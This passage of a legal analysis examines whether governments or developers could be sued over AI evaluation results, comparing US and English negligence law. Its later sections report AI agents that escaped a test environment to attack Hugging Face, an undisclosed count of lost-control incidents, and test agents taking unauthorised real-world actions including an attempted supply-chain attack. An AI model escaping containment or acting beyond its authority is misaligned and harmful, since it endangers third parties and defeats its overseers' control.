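Congress kept several exceptions. One protects "discretionary functions", which roughly means decisions involving policy judgement. It applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused" (quoted in *Collins v. United States*), so even a bad decision can be immune. Another bars claims arising out of misrepresentation, libel, slander or interference with contracts. A claimant whose case falls outside the exceptions still has to prove carelessness.

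### An airliner and a polio vaccine

In July 1973 a fire broke out in a lavatory of a Boeing 707 flown by the Brazilian airline Varig. The pilot landed near Paris, but smoke and toxic gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and victims' families sued the US government, which had certified the 707's design in 1958. They argued that the bin for used paper towels had never met the fire-safety rules and that inspectors should have noticed.

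The Justice Department's *Reply Brief for the United States* argued that the FAA, the aviation regulator, did not have to check every part of every aircraft it certified. The manufacturer had the duty to comply, and government inspectors spot-checked its work. Chief Justice Burger (1984), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, sided with the government. An agency with few engineers and many aircraft has to decide how closely to inspect them, and Burger considered this a policy decision that courts should not second-guess through lawsuits. The inspectors' own work was also immune, because the claimants alleged only that the inspectors had missed particular items. The Ninth Circuit's *Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America v. United States*, decided soon afterwards, read the ruling as granting immunity both for issuing a certificate and for negligently failing to inspect during certification.

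Rice (1985), in the paper *United States v. Varig*, argued that the decision had further confused the law on negligent inspections. Cass (1987) traced the problem to the 1950s, when the Supreme Court had suggested several vague tests for the exception.

The Supreme Court gave a clearer test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he caught polio from a dose of Orimune, an oral vaccine, and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed Orimune without first getting test data that the rules required, and had released the batch that infected him although it did not meet safety standards.

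Under the test, a judge first asks whether the official had any choice. If a law, regulation or agency policy prescribed a specific course of action, the official had none, and the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the judge asks whether it involved the kind of policy judgement that Congress meant to shield. The Court let the family's case go ahead because officials who licensed a vaccine without the required data would have broken a rule, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

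Under these rulings, the US centre would probably be immune for deciding how many attempts to make or how high to set the token limit, because those decisions depend on staff and money. It would be more exposed if it required two people to read every transcript before anyone signed a result, and staff then signed without reading them. A scientific mistake, such as misreading a transcript, falls in between. In later litigation over oral polio vaccine, *In re Sabin* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to protect officials who had misapplied a scientific standard, because they had no policy choice to make. An agency that fears lawsuits therefore has an unfortunate reason to keep its testing rules vague.

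### A bad appraisal and a badly built house

Even if the US centre had broken one of its own rules, the hospital would still face the exception for misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple had bought a house after a Federal Housing Administration appraiser carelessly missed a serious defect, and cracks later appeared in the walls and ceilings. The Supreme Court ruled against the couple, even though the law required the seller to show them the government's appraisal. It held that "misrepresentation" in the Act includes careless statements as well as deliberate lies, and that the couple had lost money by relying on a careless statement.

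Onilea Neal had more success in *Block v. Neal* (1983). She had borrowed from another federal agency, the Farmers Home Administration, to build a prefabricated house in Tennessee. An agency official inspected the work, but the house had numerous defects. The Supreme Court let her claim proceed because she alleged that officials had supervised the builder badly, which she could prove without showing that she had relied on anything they told her.

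The hospital's legal position is much closer to that of the couple in Virginia. The hospital could argue that the centre tested the model badly, but the bad test harmed the hospital only because it read the result. The patient never read the statement, but that gives her only limited help. In *Baroni v. United States* (1981), a federal appeals court rejected homeowners' claims over a mistaken flood calculation, even though the government had given the calculation to the developer of their estate, not to them.

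The patient would probably lose too, though less certainly than the hospital. Her best argument is that she suffered a physical injury, because misrepresentation in American law mainly concerns business losses. In *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines* (1967), an appeals court held the government responsible after air traffic controllers failed to tell a pilot that visibility had worsened, and treated the failure as carelessness in running a service. But pilots depend on controllers minute by minute, whereas the US centre runs no service for hospitals.

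A developer would have the same difficulty if the centre wrongly reported that its model was dangerous. The exceptions for libel, slander and interference with contracts would bar most claims for damages. The developer could ask NIST to correct the text under the Information Quality Act of 2000, but in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody an enforceable right to a correction.

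### Careless words in English law

English law has no equivalent list of exceptions. Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people can sue a government department over its employees' carelessness much as they could sue a private employer. The defendant in a claim over a UK AISI result would be the institute's parent department. The claimant's main difficulty would be showing that the institute owed them a duty of care. English courts are reluctant to find such a duty when careless words cause only financial loss, because a statement can reach an unlimited number of people.

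The modern law begins with *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963 by the House of Lords, then the highest court. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but gave the answer "without responsibility". The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The judges accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person they know will rely on it, even without a contract. But the agency lost its case because the bank had refused responsibility in its reply.

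In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords considered a statement published to many people. Caparo bought shares in a company, and eventually the whole company, after reading audited accounts that showed a healthy profit. It alleged that the company had made a loss and that the auditors had been careless. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit so that existing shareholders could supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. An adviser generally owes a duty only if it knows which person or group will receive the statement and what kind of decision they will use it for.

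Under *Caparo*, the hospital would probably lose if it had found the signed statement on UK AISI's website, because the institute publishes for governments, researchers and the public, with no particular hospital or purchase in mind. The hospital could win if an official who knew it was about to buy the model had sent it the result as guidance.

A disclaimer would not necessarily protect the institute in that second situation. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which covers government departments, a notice cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, and can exclude liability for other losses only if that is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on a disclaimer against the buyer of a modest house. A court would be more likely to find a disclaimer against a hospital reasonable, because a hospital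 has lawyers and technical staff.

The institute would have a stronger legal position if it described what it did. The statement "This snapshot failed ten attempts at this simulation, which is consistent with a success rate of up to 31%" does not exclude any liability, and it leaves the hospital little to misread. If the count is right, the hospital would also struggle to identify a false statement.

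### A fishing boat and a home-built aircraft

Two Court of Appeal decisions, a year apart, show how much liability depends on the kind of harm. In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), a couple had bought a fishing boat with an official safety certificate. A government surveyor had miscalculated the boat's stability, and once the mistake was discovered, the boat could not get a new certificate and was almost worthless. The court ruled against the couple because the government issued such certificates to keep people safe at sea, not to protect buyers from a bad bargain, and because the surveyor did not know who might later buy the boat when he issued this one.

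*Perrett v Collins* (1998) concerned a light aircraft that an amateur had built from a kit and fitted with a gearbox that did not suit the propeller. An inspector from the Popular Flying Association, a private body with official authority to inspect such aircraft, certified it as fit for a test flight. The aircraft crashed, and a passenger sued for his injuries. The court held that the inspector and the association owed him a duty of care. The inspection existed to protect people like him, and the aircraft could not lawfully have flown without the certificate.

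The hospital's repair bill resembles the Reemans' loss. The patient's injury resembles Mr Perrett's, but her claim is weaker than his because UK AISI cannot stop a model from being released and the hospital needed no certificate to use it. Criminals also directly caused the harm, and English courts rarely hold a public body liable for failing to prevent someone else's crime. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a negligence claim even though the victim had called the emergency number shortly before her former partner killed her.

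The patient would therefore probably lose in England as well. Her chances would improve a good deal if Britain replaced voluntary tests with compulsory approvals.

### Whether the signature changes the answer

The digital signature has almost no effect on liability. The government's appraisal of the Virginia house would still have been a misrepresentation if it had been cryptographically signed, and the bank's letter in *Hedley Byrne* would still have disclaimed responsibility. The table shows how other changes to the example would affect a claim.

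| Change | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| The institute adds a digital signature and changes nothing else | No difference | No difference |
| It writes that the model "cannot" attack a company network | Misrepresentation exception still bars the hospital's claim | Easier to prove the statement false and careless, but the hospital still needs a duty of care |
| It sends the result to the hospital to help with this purchase | Exception still applies | Hospital may well have a claim |
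| It adopts a strict checking procedure and staff ignore it | Discretionary function exception may fall away; misrepresentation exception remains | Evidence of carelessness, but no duty by itself |
| It approves the model under a compulsory scheme | Depends on whether officials broke a specific rule | Patient's claim moves closer to *Perrett* |

Signing could still raise the risk of liability indirectly. An institute that takes signing seriously will write down who must check a result before anyone uses the private key. If three of five scientists have to approve each statement, the system will also record who approved it and when. In the United States, a claimant needs a rule like this to get past the discretionary function exception, and the record may show that somebody broke the rule. The institute could reduce this risk by requiring only steps that it can carry out every time.

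A signature has some value as evidence, though federal rules already let a party introduce many official publications without a witness to prove they are genuine, and let a qualified person certify an electronic copy by comparing its hash with the original's. A signature would help most when the two sides have saved different versions of a page that an institute edited, as UK AISI and CAISI edited their Kimi K3 assessment. The Commerce Department restricts its employees' testimony in private lawsuits, so a court may have to rely on the document alone. In Britain, the Electronic Communications Act 2000 lets courts admit electronic signatures as evidence that a document is authentic and unaltered.

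A second government's signature on a joint statement adds little liability. A British hospital harmed by a CAISI statement could not use the Federal Tort Claims Act, since the Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the Act excludes all claims for injuries suffered abroad. The State Immunity Act 1978 would generally keep the claim out of British courts too, because CAISI did its work in the United States. An American hospital that sued the British government in a US court would face the same exceptions for misrepresentation and discretionary functions, because the US law on foreign states also contains them.

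Private testers would have less protection from lawsuits than government institutes. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not make the government liable for its contractors' carelessness, so people harmed by a report from one of the verification organisations in the MONITOR or FRONTIER bills would sue the organisation under state law. The organisation might argue that it shared the government's immunity when it followed official instructions, but that argument might fail, so it would need insurance.

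### Whether a government result would protect the developer

Because the government is hard to sue, the hospital and the patient would probably sue the developer instead. The developer might show the court the institute's favourable result in its defence. Two American cases about medical products indicate how much that could help.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter "premarket approval", its strictest review, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. Federal law forbids states to add their own safety requirements for medical devices to the federal ones. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that a state lawsuit over the design or label would impose such a requirement, so the approval protected Medtronic from Riegel's claims.

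In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Diana Levine, a musician, could keep the damages a Vermont jury had awarded her against the drugmaker Wyeth. She had lost part of her arm after a clinic wrongly injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, Phenergan, into an artery. The FDA had approved the drug and its warning label, but Congress had not barred states from setting their own requirements for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

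A developer relying on a voluntary AI test would have a weaker defence than Wyeth's, which failed. Neither institute approves models, no statute blocks lawsuits under state law because of their results, and a developer can usually improve its safeguards whenever it likes. None of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer would have a better argument if a regulator ordered it to keep a model exactly as approved. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court protected makers of generic drugs because federal law did not let them change their labels on their own.

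A good result could still help persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. American courts generally treat compliance with official standards as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof. A bad result could help the plaintiff. UK AISI needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests, and a victim of a similar attack could use that finding to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger. A signed and dated statement would make it difficult for a company to argue later that the warning it received was milder or came too late.

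### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyber-attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing, and had escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

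The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported OpenAI's spokesperson's reply that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

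Government testing has no visible role in the case so far. The complaint's introduction relies on OpenAI's own tests, policies and public promises, and the press accounts of the suit do not mention UK AISI or the US centre.

A favourable government result probably would not help OpenAI here either. California's complaint is about how the company contained and monitored its models, and a test of what a model can do would not answer it. A signed finding from before July that a model could attack company networks might help California, because it would support the state's claim that OpenAI should have expected trouble. If a developer advertised a government measurement as an approval, the state could add that to its list of misleading statements without having to show that any particular customer had relied on the advertisement.

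The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. With numbered, signed incident reports, investigators would at least have known how many to ask for.

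The financial risk depends on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices, and it is asking for a court order to change them, which may matter most to OpenAI.

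### When the test itself does the harm

Running tests is probably a bigger legal risk for an institute than signing the results. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents in its tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which failed because the targeted software project's maintainer refused the malicious code. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of its security alert, and its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

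Without any damage, nobody would have much of a negligence claim. But if the code had got through and disabled the hospital's computers, the hospital's claim would not depend on having read or relied on any statement, so *Caparo* would not bar it. A disclaimer on UK AISI's website would not help against a victim who had never seen it. The department also could not easily argue that it had merely failed to prevent someone else's wrongdoing, since its own staff had set the agents running. The hospital might still struggle to recover its financial loss, because English law is cautious about claims for lost money and working time where nothing physical has broken, but an injured patient would not face that obstacle.

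The argument would then be about whether UK AISI had taken reasonable care. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, which it called common practice in frontier testing. That would help its defence, because English courts usually accept a professional practice that responsible experts support, provided it has a logical basis. The experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about the incident as a whole. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected, "You just don't test without monitoring." But Hobbhahn also thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start, so the two agreed about monitoring,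 the issue that would matter most in court.

UK AISI's own report could help a claimant. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also disclosed that it already used finer controls on network access in all its other tests, which suggests that it could have used them in this one. Faulty instructions in some of the tasks led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules.

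A US centre that caused similar harm could not use the misrepresentation exception, since nobody would have relied on a statement. It would argue instead that allowing internet access was a policy choice between realism and safety. That argument might well succeed, unless the centre's own rules required live monitoring and staff went ahead without it.

Fear of lawsuits could make testers less candid about such incidents. English law reduces this problem slightly. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, and a court may consider whether requiring more precautions would discourage a desirable activity. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on its security, describing what it had changed and what work remained. Those changes should make another incident less likely, but if one happened, the victim could use the August report to show that the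 institute already knew of the danger.
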